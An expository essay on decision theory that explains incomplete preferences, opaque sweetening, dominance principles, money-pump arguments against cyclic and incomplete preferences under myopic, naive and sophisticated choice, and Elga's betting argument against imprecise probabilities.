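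The case against the compromise job is that no way of settling her conflict makes it the best option. A more practical objection is that a coin toss between law and the clarinet would have an expected utility of 7 on both functions. If she ranks lotteries by the multi-utility formula, she prefers the toss to the compromise job, so maximality also rules out the job once the toss is available. More generally, with finitely many options and functions, an option that is best on no weighting does worse on every function than some lottery over the others. The two rules therefore differ over such an option only when the agent cannot randomise or does not rank lotteries by the formula.

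Under Bewley's inertia rule, an agent leaves the status quo only for something she strictly prefers. Between law and the clarinet, our chooser keeps whichever career she already has. She would leave soured law for law at full pay, but not for music. The woman who is unsure about the start-up likewise keeps whichever job she has, the steady post or the start-up. Unlike maximality, the rule predicts a reluctance to switch, and economists have used incomplete preferences to explain why people stick with what they have. The rule also prevents our chooser from swapping law for the clarinet and then the clarinet for soured law, since she refuses the first exchange. But it gives no guidance to a graduate with several offers and no job, and where someone ends up can depend on where she started.

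Each of these rules derives what an agent may choose from what she prefers. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley suggests that the relationship between preference and rational permission is subtler than that. The argument is based on a puzzle about a sequence of choices involving a scuba-diving holiday and a safari, which the chooser cannot compare with each other.

### Two closed boxes and a dollar

The multi-utility formula ranks some lotteries whose prizes the agent cannot rank, and Caspar Hare's puzzle of opaque sweetening tests whether it ranks them correctly. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) considers someone who has no preference between A and B, and still has none if either is slightly improved. Hare thinks this attitude may feel like "tortured ambivalence". In our chooser's case, a fair coin toss has determined which of two closed boxes contains a law contract and which contains a clarinet contract.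 Someone then adds $1 to the left-hand box, and the chooser may take either box.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | law + $1 | clarinet + $1 |
| Right box | clarinet | law |

Under the formula, she should take the dollar, because the right box has an expected utility of 7 on both functions and the left box has slightly more on both. All three choice rules then permit only the left box, though the inertia rule applies only if there is a status quo. This argument assumes the formula, so it will not convince anyone who doubts it.

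A more direct argument uses a principle known as Stochastic Dominance. Under this principle, she should prefer one gamble to another if, for every outcome, it gives her at least as good a chance of getting something at least as preferred, and for some outcome, a better chance. The left box meets this condition because both boxes give her an even chance of law or the clarinet, and only the left one adds a dollar.

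On the other side, she can reason about what each box contains. If the coin landed heads, she is choosing between law with an extra dollar in the left box and the clarinet in the right. If it landed tails, she is choosing between the clarinet with an extra dollar in the left box and law in the right. She has no preference in either case. She knows that she would not prefer the left box if she looked inside both, so it is hard to see why rationality should require her to prefer it now. This argument relies on a principle called Statewise Maximality, which says that if she may lack a preference for one gamble's outcome over the other's in every state, she may lack a preference for that gamble.

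Hare cautiously sided with the argument from chances. Ralf Bader, in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), defended Stochastic Dominance even where outcomes are incomparable, while Miriam Schoenfield has defended the view that refusing the dollar is permissible. Ryan Doody, who also rejects the requirement to take it, has shown that the dispute is difficult to settle by adding principles. His *Hard Choices Made Harder* proves that no decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences can satisfy a handful of individually plausible constraints.

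Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply to the claim that you may adopt the attitude you know you would have with full information. Suppose one gamble gives you a prize if a fair coin lands heads and a better prize if it lands tails, and another gamble swaps the prizes. You know that you will not be indifferent between the gambles once you see the coin, but you should be indifferent now. So it is not always permissible to adopt an attitude you know you would have with full information. Anyone who defends the claim has to explain why you may adopt a lack of preference in advance but not a lack of indifference.

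Schoenfield also argued that the point of ranking gambles is to get outcomes that we prefer, and that the left box cannot help our chooser to do that. One way to develop this thought is to ignore every state in which she has no preference between the outcomes, and to go by the remaining states. Francis and Gustafsson show that this leads to a cycle. Let L⁺ be a slightly improved law career, and consider three gambles over three equally likely states:

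- G₁ gives L⁺, C, L;
- G₂ gives L, L⁺, C;
- G₃ gives C, L, L⁺.

She would prefer G₁ to G₂, because G₁ is better in the first state and there is a gap between them in the other two. By the same reasoning, she would prefer G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁.

They suggest that she should consider the reasons behind her preferences instead. Artistic fulfilment favours the left box if the coin landed tails and favours the right box just as strongly if it landed heads, so it favours neither overall. Income favours the left box by the extra dollar. Nothing she cares about favours the right box overall, even though her preferences between the outcomes are incomplete.

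Their main argument starts from outcomes that she can easily compare. If a fair coin decides whether she gets a law career or poison, it should not matter to her which side brings which. The same is true of the clarinet and poison. They then consider four gambles over three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | law | clarinet | poison |
| Second | poison | clarinet | law |
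| Third | clarinet | poison | law |
| Fourth | clarinet | law | poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that poison and one of the careers swap states. According to the Sure-Thing Principle, she can ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome, so she should be indifferent at each step. By Transitivity, she should then be indifferent between the first gamble and the fourth. Both give poison in the third state, so she can ignore that state too. That leaves two even gambles on law and the clarinet, with the outcomes in opposite states. She should be indifferent between them, and therefore between the boxes before anyone adds the dollar. The dollar improves the left box whichever way the coin landed, so she should take that box.

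This argument does not assume that she can compare law with the clarinet, even indirectly, because the ways in which they are better than poison may be incomparable. Someone who wants to keep the permission to refuse must reject Transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle or the claim about poison. The Sure-Thing Principle is the most promising one to reject, since it is closely related to Independence, and some philosophers and economists think it reasonable to violate Independence by paying extra for certainty. But people who do so have a specific reason to care about certainty, and that reason does not apply here because neither box offers certainty.

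### A coin toss that beats a job

Even if she should take the dollar, the formula has another consequence that is harder to accept. It implies that she prefers a coin toss between law and the clarinet to the compromise job, even though she does not prefer either career she could win to that job.

Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, thinks that such a preference would be inexplicable in someone who does not care about coin tosses for their own sake. He proposes a principle, Negative Dominance, that rules it out. Under this principle, an agent who prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. The principle permits her to take the dollar, because the left box might contain law with an extra dollar, which she prefers to law, and the right box might contain law.

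Lederman's example is Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks and cannot rank certain trades between them. In the Hard Game, she gets four matchsticks for two marbles if a coin lands heads, and four marbles for two matchsticks if it lands tails. She prefers neither trade to keeping what she has. On average, though, the game gains her one matchstick and one marble, which she would gladly accept as a gift.

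Mira could reply that averages are misleading here, because she will never receive the average. But Independence leads to the same preference without averaging across the two goods. The notation (4, −2) means a gain of four matchsticks and a loss of two marbles.

1. Mira values each good linearly and is neutral about risk, so she is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks. The same is true of four marbles.
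2. By Independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a die roll with four equally likely results: (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. Improve the second result to (−4, 4) and the fourth to (4, −4). She now prefers the die roll to what she has.
4. The results (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in marbles, so she can replace both with their average, (4, −2). Likewise, (−4, 4) and (0, 4) become (−2, 4). This leaves the Hard Game, which she must therefore prefer to what she has.

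Every multi-utility representation implies Independence, so anyone who gives up Completeness but keeps Negative Dominance has to give up the representation too. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, shows that this position is consistent by constructing a theory with Negative Dominance, Stochastic Dominance and a weakened form of Independence.

Francis and Gustafsson would rather reject Negative Dominance. Suppose that a new employee can have $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, or an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. If she values both money and holidays linearly, she may reasonably prefer the first package to the gamble because it is better on average on both counts, even if she does not prefer it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes. Her preference has an obvious explanation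 in terms of money and holidays, which weakens Lederman's charge that such preferences are inexplicable. Lederman would answer that looking at the averages overlooks that more of one good always comes with less of the other.

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024), later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, uses Negative Dominance to argue against incomparability itself. The argument is about which lotteries are better, not which ones an agent prefers. Suppose that lives in law and music are incomparable in value, and that a coin toss decides the careers of two people, Carla and Ben.

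| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Carla law, Ben clarinet | Carla clarinet, Ben law |
| Second lottery | Carla law + $1,000, Ben law | both clarinet |

The second lottery gives Carla a better prospect than the first and gives Ben the same one, so it seems better overall. The paper calls the principle behind this judgement Personal Good. But neither outcome of the second lottery is better than either outcome of the first. For example, two lawyers are neither better nor worse than a lawyer and a clarinettist, and an extra $1,000 does not change that. Negative Dominance, restated for betterness, therefore implies that the second lottery is not better. If both principles are true, the two lives cannot be incomparable. The argument needs some further assumptions, mainly that exchanging one person's life for an incomparable one makes the outcomes incomparable, and that this incomparability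 remains after some small improvement or worsening.

Tarsney and colleagues think that the most natural response for a believer in incomparability is to reject Negative Dominance. The multi-utility formula supports this response, because if we add up the two people's utilities, the first lottery is worth 14 on both functions and the second slightly more. Those who think that our chooser may refuse the dollar can't respond this way, because the state-by-state principle they rely on implies Negative Dominance. Others might reject Personal Good, as some egalitarians already do because it ignores how equal people's lives are.

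The paper also describes a conflict between the two principles that is unrelated to incomparability. In some pairs of lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes and no upper limit on the number of people, one lottery gives every individual a better prospect but is certain to produce negative total welfare, while the other is certain to produce positive total welfare. If the better outcome is the one with more total welfare, at least one of the principles must be false in such cases. Tarsney and colleagues accept that this should make people more willing to give up whichever principle fails there in finite cases too, which weakens their argument for Completeness.

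## Myopic, naive and sophisticated choosers

Rules such as maximality specify what an agent may pick from a single set of options. A money pump presents several sets in sequence, so whether an agent loses anything also depends on how it handles later choices. Theorists draw such a sequence as a decision tree. Each point where the agent chooses is a choice node, and each branch from it leads to a final result or another node. A plan specifies what to choose at every node the agent can reach while following it.

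### Three ways through a decision tree

A myopic chooser judges each choice as if it were the only one she would ever make. She accepts a trade if she prefers what she would get to what she would give up.

A naive chooser considers where each plan available in the whole tree would lead, decides which of these results she would choose if she could pick from all of them directly, and takes the first step towards one of them. She does not ask whether she will take the remaining steps. For example, someone who has never kept up exercise for more than two months chooses naively if she buys a year's gym membership because the best plan available to her is to buy it and then go every week.

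A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction to predict what she will actually do. She first works out what she would choose at the last node on each branch, then uses those predictions at the nodes before, and so on back to the start. At the gym's front desk, she would predict that she will stop going in February, and compare the price of a year's membership with the value of a few weeks' exercise.

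Gustafsson traces backward induction to an 1875 work by the mathematician Arthur Cayley and to von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. He also cites a 1955–56 paper by the economist Robert Strotz about people who plan their spending over time and later want to depart from the plan. He takes the distinction between naive and sophisticated choice from Robert Pollak (1968) and Peter Hammond (1976). Strotz's spenders run into trouble because their preferences change, whereas the agent in a money pump loses money even though its preferences stay the same throughout.

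Backward induction starts with a prediction of the choice at the last node. Gustafsson bases this prediction on Decision-Tree Separability, his assumption that what is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach. Under this assumption, a rational agent at the last node takes whichever remaining option it prefers, regardless of how it got there.

### The standard pump and the foresight reply

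The academic with three contracts prefers the full professorship (A) to the associate professorship (B), B to the assistant professorship (C), and C to A. To simplify the dean's scheme, suppose that only the last swap costs money. Let A⁻ be the full professorship less $20. The academic prefers A to A⁻, A⁻ to B, and C to A⁻. He knows in advance which offers the dean will make, and that the dean will stop as soon as the academic refuses one.

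| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | swaps A for C and hears the second offer | keeps A |
| Second | swaps C for B and hears the third offer | keeps C |
| Third | swaps B for A⁻ | keeps B |

If the academic is myopic, he accepts all three offers, because each gives him something he prefers to what he holds. He ends up with A⁻ when he could have kept A.

If he is naive, he first asks which of the four possible results, A, C, B and A⁻, is worth choosing. He prefers some other result to each of them, so maximality permits none. Gustafsson therefore considers a more lenient rule, the Uncovered-Choice Rule. It excludes a result X only if the academic prefers some other available result both to X and to everything he ranks below X. The rule permits A, B and C but excludes A⁻, because he prefers A both to A⁻ and to B, the only result he ranks below A⁻.

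If he aims for A, he refuses the first offer and keeps his money. If he aims for B, he accepts the first two offers and intends to refuse the third. But when the third offer comes, only B and A⁻ remain, and he prefers A⁻, so he pays. If he aims for C, he may change his aim at the second offer, because once he has traded A away, the rule no longer excludes any of the three remaining results.

If he is sophisticated, he reasons backward from the third offer, where he would trade B for A⁻. He would therefore refuse the second offer, because he prefers keeping C to ending up with A⁻. Accepting the first offer would then leave him with C. He prefers C to A, so he accepts, makes no further trades, and pays nothing.

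In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick had made the general point that someone who sees what the exploiter plans can reject the offers, since he "need not act as if he wore blinders". Rabinowicz quotes this passage in *Money Pump with Foresight* and explains why no pump of this design can exploit a sophisticated chooser. Refusing the first offer guarantees that the academic keeps A, and he correctly predicts where accepting it would lead. So he accepts only if he will end up with something he prefers to A.

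This kind of foresight is different from refusing trades one would otherwise want. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an essay on an AI forum, describes a pizza eater with cyclic tastes in toppings who does the latter in order to do better in the end. The sophisticated academic never acts against his preferences in that way. He refuses the second offer because he prefers C to what accepting it would bring.

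### When the exploiter repeats the offer

By the 1990s many philosophers thought that foresight protected agents from money pumps. Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that sophisticated choosers are safe from them. In autumn 1997 he discovered a money pump that works against sophisticated choosers, which he published in 2000.

In this version the dean is persistent. He makes exactly three offers, and if the academic refuses one, he repeats it. The final contract then depends only on how many offers the academic accepts: A for none, C for one, B for two and A⁻ for all three. (In the original, every trade costs a little.)

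The academic would accept the last offer whatever he held, because it would give him something he prefers and no further offers would follow. He would also accept the second offer, whether or not he had accepted the first. If he had accepted the first, accepting the second would make three acceptances in all and lead to A⁻, while refusing it would make two and lead to B, and he prefers A⁻. If he had refused the first, accepting the second would lead to B and refusing it would lead to C, and he prefers B. At the start, therefore, accepting leads to A⁻ and refusing leads to B, so he accepts and ends up paying for the contract he already had.

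Refusing no longer protects him, because it no longer lets him keep A. Rabinowicz proved that the scheme works for preference cycles of any length and any number of offers, as long as the small payments never reverse a preference.

The scheme requires the academic to trust his own rationality even at nodes that he could reach only by choosing irrationally. In 1987 the game theorist Ken Binmore challenged this feature of backward induction, asking why someone who has just chosen irrationally should be expected to choose rationally next. Suppose the academic believes that if he accepted the first offer, he would refuse the other two and end up with C, but that if he refused it, he would choose sensibly and end up with B. Since he prefers B to C, he should refuse the first offer, and so he doesn't pay. Accepting it would be irrational, so the mistakes he predicts would come only after an irrational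 choice, when nothing guarantees that he would choose well.

Rabinowicz thought that in a short sequence an agent could dismiss a past lapse as an isolated mistake. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, replied that this does not help if the agent had little confidence in its rationality to begin with, and that two isolated mistakes in a row would be quite a coincidence. (Dougherty also charges Rabinowicz with a slip for claiming that only the final node lies beyond an irrational choice. But Rabinowicz was writing about the standard pump, for which the claim is true.)

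Dougherty's own pump does not use backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she has a pint of each. A seller offers her strawberry in exchange for her vanilla and some money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Accepting any one offer replaces a pint with one she prefers, whatever she does about the others. So she accepts all three, and ends up with a pint of each flavour and less money. Her reasoning requires her to assume only that her choice about one offer does not cause her choices about the others, not that she will choose rationally later.

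The method works only if her preferences between flavours stay the same however much of each she has. It therefore doesn't extend to indivisible alternatives such as the academic's contracts, since he can hold only one at a time. Dougherty also concedes that it doesn't work on someone whose tastes are cyclic for single pints but not for larger collections.

### The Upfront Money Pump

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids the problem of trust by reversing the order of the offers and ending the sequence when an offer is accepted instead of when one is refused. The academic again starts with A.

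| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | pays $20 and keeps the full professorship (A⁻) | hears the second offer |
| Second | swaps A for B | hears the third offer |
| Third | swaps A for C | keeps A |

At the third node he would take C, because he prefers it to A. At the second node, refusing would therefore lead to C, and he prefers B to C, so he would take B. At the first node, refusing would lead to B, and he prefers A⁻ to B, so he pays. In effect he pays the dean $20 to stop making offers, because he foresees that he would otherwise swap his contract for one he likes less.

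At every node, the choice that backward induction recommends ends the sequence. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such decision problems BI-terminating. In these problems they need to assume only that the academic stays rational, and trusts himself to stay rational, at nodes he can reach by rational choices. Their proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that it is rational to refuse the first offer. The academic then reaches the second node without having made any irrational choice.
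2. Suppose that it is also rational to refuse the second offer. He would then expect to choose rationally at the third node and take C. But he prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer is irrational after all. This contradicts the supposition.
3. So he would accept the second offer and get B. He can predict this at the first node, where he prefers A⁻ to B. Refusing the first offer is therefore irrational, which contradicts the first supposition.

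The proof does not rely on how the chooser would behave after an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that there is no similar proof for the pump with repeated offers.

The loss can be large. Suppose for each step of the cycle the academic would pay one extra cent for the contract he prefers, however much he had already paid. The dean can then prepare a sequence of about a hundred million offers, in which the last costs one cent, the one before it two cents, and so on. By the same reasoning, the academic accepts the first offer and pays $1,000,000.02 to keep the contract he already had.

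Less far-sighted agents escape this pump. A myopic academic refuses to pay $20 for nothing, refuses to swap A for B, and then swaps A for C. A naive one never regards A⁻ as worth choosing, so he refuses the first offer, and no later offer involves a payment. The standard pump works against the myopic academic, and the Upfront Money Pump against the sophisticated one. The pump with repeated offers can work against both, but only if the sophisticated one has the contested kind of trust in his rationality. In a later paper in *Mind*, Gustafsson presents a universal money pump for myopic, naive and minimally sophisticated agents, which removes the need to settle how an agent looks ahead before choosing a pump.

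A critic could object that the sophisticated academic did nothing wrong, since at the first node he cannot make his later self refuse B and C, and so cannot secure A for free. Gustafsson agrees that the first choice is rational given the academic's preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves, because they are why the academic cannot secure A. If we reverse only the academic's preference for C over A, then, using backward induction, he will refuse all three offers and keep A for free.

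Arif Ahmed defended cyclic preferences in 2017 with a policy called self-regulation. Where it can, a self-regulating agent avoids any option that might rationally lead to a result it would not have chosen from the full set at the start. The academic would not have chosen A⁻ from that set, so he refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still shows that this refusal is irrational, given the academic's preferences. He also constructs a more complicated pump in which both options at the first node lead to gambles the agent would have rejected at the start, so self-regulation cannot exclude either.

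Ahmed answers the first reply by saying that a self-regulating agent at least keeps its money in the Upfront Money Pump. Gustafsson rightly considers this irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational, but it matters a good deal for predicting whether an agent with such preferences will pay.

### From the payment to the preferences

Two principles are needed to get from the academic's $20 payment to a judgement about his preferences. Under the Principle of Unexploitability, he must not knowingly pay for what he could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's full statement, this applies only if exactly one available plan amounts to walking away from all the exploiter's offers, and following that plan would let him keep what he had for free. A plan is available if the agent can intentionally follow it, so refusing all three of the dean's offers is available to the academic even though he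 predicts that he would not do it.

Under Gustafsson's Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, preferences that force an agent into irrationality in even one possible situation, however unlikely, are irrational in every situation. This premise links the agent's irrationality in a money pump to the irrationality of the preferences themselves.

The situation does have to be possible, however. Suppose a traveller would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But if mountaineering were the only alternative to staying at home, he would go, so as not to be a coward. There is nothing odd about these preferences. Now suppose he also prefers mountaineering to staying at home when Rome is the only alternative to home. This gives him a cycle, but nobody can offer him that last choice, because offering him mountaineering would make it an alternative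 too.

Gustafsson's solution is to restrict how finely we may describe outcomes, treating two final outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. The traveller may reasonably care about cowardice, but not about which alternative he turned down. So his last preference is between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward, and he could face that choice.

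The academic might object that although he prefers A⁻ to B, he prefers B to A⁻-when-he-could-have-kept-A, and so refuses to pay. The same restriction rules out this reply. If we could always redescribe outcomes like this, no sequence of choices would count against any preferences. But the restriction gives Gustafsson the result he needs only if it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about what one could have had earlier. Gustafsson defends that claim when he argues against agents that keep to their plans.

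Rabinowicz invented the pump with repeated offers but doubted that vulnerability to it proves irrationality. He thought we should also ask whether an agent has good grounds for its preferences. For example, someone might compare three flats on rent, light and quiet, and prefer whichever of any two is better on at least two counts. If the first flat beats the second on rent and quiet, the second beats the third on rent and light, and the third beats the first on light and quiet, her preferences are cyclic, but she has an intelligible reason for each.

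He also compared an agent over time to a married couple who share their money. Suppose the couple have x. The wife ranks y first, x second and z last, while her husband would rather have z than y. An exploiter can trade the wife y for x, the husband z for y, and the wife x for z, charging for each trade. The couple then have x again and less money, although neither has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz concluded that integration over time, like agreement in a marriage, is desirable but that rationality does not require it.

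Gustafsson answers a similar comparison between a person's successive selves and separate players in a game. He argues that the players do badly because they want different things. Since the academic wants the same things at every node and knows what he has already chosen, his successive selves should coordinate easily. Rabinowicz noted that a cyclic agent does not expect its preferences to change, which makes the couple a poor model for it. Rabinowicz's point about grounds is harder to dismiss. The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability implies that no reasons, however good, could make the flat-hunter's cycle rational, and anyone who finds her reasons convincing may doubt the principle rather than her rationality.

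### Being exploited and forgoing a sure gain

Even an agent that isn't exploited can do worse than it could have done. In a case from Rabinowicz (2001), which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz discuss, the dean offers to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A⁺, which is the full professorship with a small bonus. A refusal ends the sequence, and the academic still prefers C to A⁺. By backward induction, he would keep C at the third offer, so he would keep B at the second, and so he keeps A at the first. Nobody has taken anything from him, but accepting all three offers would have given him the same job with a bonus.

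In another example, the academic may enter only one of three rooms. The first offers A⁻ or B, the second B⁻ or C, and the third C⁻ or A, where the minus sign marks a contract with a small charge. In each room, he prefers the contract with the charge. So whichever room he enters, he pays for a contract he could have had for free in another. But if he starts with A and leaves with C⁻, he has exchanged his contract for one he prefers, and the dean has had to give him a different job to collect the charge.

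In both examples the academic follows a dominated plan, meaning he prefers the result of another available plan. Gustafsson does not accept this as enough to show irrationality, because of cases with infinitely many offers. If it were enough, money pumps would be much easier to construct.

Suppose someone prefers more money to less. She has A, and an exploiter makes her an endless series of offers, each of which adds a dollar to what she has. She can stop at any point and keep the money, but if she accepts every offer, she must return all of it and pay $20. Each offer seems worth accepting, since she could take the dollar and stop at the next one. But if she always reasons this way, she loses $20.

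Critics have used this case to argue that money-pump arguments would count even someone with perfectly sensible preferences as irrational. Gustafsson replies that backward induction cannot require the chooser to accept every offer. If it did, she would know at the start that accepting the first offer leads to a loss of $20 and refusing it leads to A, so she should refuse it. To show that accepting every offer is not even permissible, he needs a more cautious rule, under which it is irrational to choose one option over another if the chosen option might rationally lead to a result worse than any to which the other might rationally lead.

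So she can avoid being exploited, but only by forgoing a gain. Every plan open to her is dominated, because wherever she stops, stopping one offer later would have given her another dollar, and never stopping is even worse. If following a dominated plan showed that her preferences were irrational, it would be irrational to prefer more money to less.

Ending the sequence at the first opportunity can't always be right, because the exploiter could begin by inviting her to pay $10 to be left alone. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should act only on a rationale she would still find compelling at the later nodes it leads to. No particular number of dollars is special, so a plan to stop at a million would seem arbitrary once she got there. He concludes that she should walk away with A. This is hard to accept, since someone who stopped arbitrarily at a million dollars would be a million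 dollars better off.

His distinction between exploitation and forgone gains does not depend on that advice, but it has its own weakness. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that the Upfront Money Pump is the case of the missed bonus with a cost for accepting the first offer instead of a benefit at the end. The academic ends up with A when he could have had A⁺ in the missed-bonus case, and with A⁻ when he could have had A in the Upfront Money Pump. The cases differ only in where he started and whether someone else profits, and it is not obvious why either should matter so much to his rationality.

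One could also count dominated plans as a sign of irrationality only in finite trees. The endless offers would then not be a counterexample, because an expected-utility maximiser with foresight and stable preferences never follows a dominated plan in a finite tree. Gustafsson's separate reason for singling out exploitation is that giving an exploiter something for nothing seems worrying in a way that merely missing a better result does not. Anyone who doesn't share that intuition could accept the narrower rule, and the three-rooms example would then already be enough to show that cyclic preferences are irrational.

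## Money pumps against incomplete preferences

The academic with cyclic preferences pays because at every step he prefers the next contract to the one he would otherwise have. Someone with a preferential gap between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist cannot rank the two, and so has no preference about swapping one for the other. A money pump against her must therefore rely on choices that her preferences permit but do not require, and decision theorists disagree about whether such a pump can show that anything is wrong with the preferences themselves.

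### Two swaps and a pay cut

Suppose this chooser has a contract for the law career (L). She prefers it to the same career with a $1,000 pay cut (L ≻ L⁻), but, as before, the cut does not make the law career comparable to the clarinet career (L⁻ ∥ C). A trader offers to swap her law contract for a clarinet contract. If she accepts, he offers to swap the clarinet contract for the law contract with the pay cut. She knows about both offers from the start. Neither swap goes against any of her preferences, yet if she makes both, she has lost $1,000 for nothing.

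Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump and traces it to a 1997 work by Ruth Chang. Martin Peterson's *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice* (2007) uses a money pump to attack parity, an idea Chang defends. His central premise is that value guides choice, so we may not choose the less valuable of two objects but may choose either of two equally valuable ones. He also argued that the agent must be free to make the first trade. Gustafsson objects that this assumes a myopic agent. An agent with foresight can see the second offer coming, and whether she may give up law depends on where giving it up could lead.

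Even if she may make the first swap, rationality doesn't require her to make it or the next one. In the Upfront Money Pump, by contrast, rationality requires the academic to go along with the dean. Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza drew this distinction in 2010. A pump is forcing if rationality requires every step towards the loss, and non-forcing if no step is irrational but at least one is optional.

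A non-forcing pump is an unreliable way to make money. The chooser may stop once she has the clarinet contract, and the trader will then have only exchanged one contract for another, which doesn't harm her and may not benefit him. The pump is also a weak argument against her preferences, because she could follow a further rule that settles the optional choices without contradicting any of those preferences.

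Bewley's inertia rule does this, since it forbids her to give up law for something she does not prefer. But suppose the trader's second offer is the law career with an extra $1,000 (L⁺), which she prefers to L but not to C. She could get L⁺ by accepting both offers. Under the inertia rule, however, she refuses the clarinet and never receives the second offer. Looking ahead does not help, because she can predict that she would refuse to trade the clarinet for L⁺. Accepting the first offer would therefore leave her with the clarinet, which she does not prefer to law.

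This is the single-sweetening pump, although nobody pumps any money out of her. She follows a dominated plan, since she prefers L⁺ to L, but she keeps what she had. By Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability she has done nothing irrational. (Maximality would let her accept both offers, and would also let her refuse.)

### Two bets that guarantee five dollars

A well-known argument against imprecise beliefs also relies on a missed gain. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) considers an agent whose probability for some proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, is the whole range from 10 to 80 per cent. She cares only about money and values every dollar equally. Someone offers her Bet A and, immediately afterwards, Bet B.

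| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

She knows in advance that both bets are coming and that her view of H will not change in between. Taking both guarantees her $5, while refusing both gains her nothing. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent will take at least one of the bets.

An agent with a precise probability p always expects to gain from at least one of the bets. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive when p is below 0.6, and Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Every p meets at least one of these conditions. For the agent with the wide range of probabilities, the expected value of Bet A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. If she may refuse a bet whenever some probability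 in her range gives it a negative expected value, she may refuse both and miss the certain $5 she would get by accepting both.

Isaac Levi accepted this consequence. In his view, an agent need not rely on the same probability in two separate decisions. Elga finds that implausible but admits he has no further argument. Someone who thinks only exploitation reveals irrationality could agree with Levi, because the agent who refuses both bets ends up where she started. But Gustafsson's reason for excusing missed gains came from an endless series of offers, and it does not apply to a choice about two bets.

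Other defenders of imprecise beliefs agreed that refusing both bets is irrational and looked for a rule that forbids it. Elga had considered several. If the agent bets as though her probability were the midpoint of her range, 45 per cent, she must value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, so the range no longer serves its purpose. On another proposal, refusing Bet A narrows her range to between 60 and 80 per cent, which makes Bet B attractive. Elga replies that the agent's choice is not evidence about H. If it were, someone unsure about the weather who put on a rain poncho would have to become confident of rain.

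The most common reply relies on maximin, a rule that ranks options by their lowest expected value across the range. An agent following maximin would refuse either bet on its own. But if she had already taken Bet A, she would take Bet B, because taking it would guarantee her $5, while refusing it would leave her with a lowest expected value of −$5. If she had refused Bet A, she would also refuse Bet B, whose lowest expected value is −$7.50. If she foresees these later choices, she knows at the start that taking Bet A will lead to $5 and refusing it will lead to nothing, so she takes both bets.

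Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out these figures and credits the point to several people, including Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. Jake Chandler made the same point in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, as did Bradley and Steele (2014) in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*. Bradley and Steele also argue more generally that Elga's assumptions are too strong. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that maximin escapes his argument, but added that the rule has surprising consequences in other cases, such as sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

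Mahtani thinks the reply fails for the more general reason that agents with imprecise beliefs can't predict their own bets. Someone unsure whether it will rain in London on a distant New Year's Day might pay 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does, but she could just as easily refuse on a whim. Once the agent has refused Bet A, Bet B is a similar gamble, in which she puts in $10 to get back $25 if H is true. She doesn't know whether she would take it, so she can't plan around her choice. Mahtani concludes that the real puzzle is why people who bet so erratically should bet consistently when someone offers them the two bets together.

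This is a good objection to maximin as a description of people, but an agent could in principle follow the rule without wavering, and its behaviour would still show that it had no precise probability. If its probability for H ranged from 10 to 80 per cent, it would pay at most 10 cents for a dollar ticket on H and at most 20 cents for a dollar ticket against H. For an agent with a precise probability, the two maximum prices would add up to a dollar.

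However, maximin does not help defend preferential gaps. It gives every option a single score, so an agent that follows it has complete preferences. The reply protects imprecise beliefs from Elga's bets by removing the gaps those beliefs might otherwise cause.

Such an agent may have other problems. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) consider someone with complete preferences who dislikes betting when her evidence is unclear. She would rather bet that a coin landed heads than that extraterrestrial life exists, and she would rather bet that it landed tails than that no such life exists. Suppose she will learn whether the coin and the facts about life "match", meaning that either the coin landed heads and there is life, or it landed tails and there is none.

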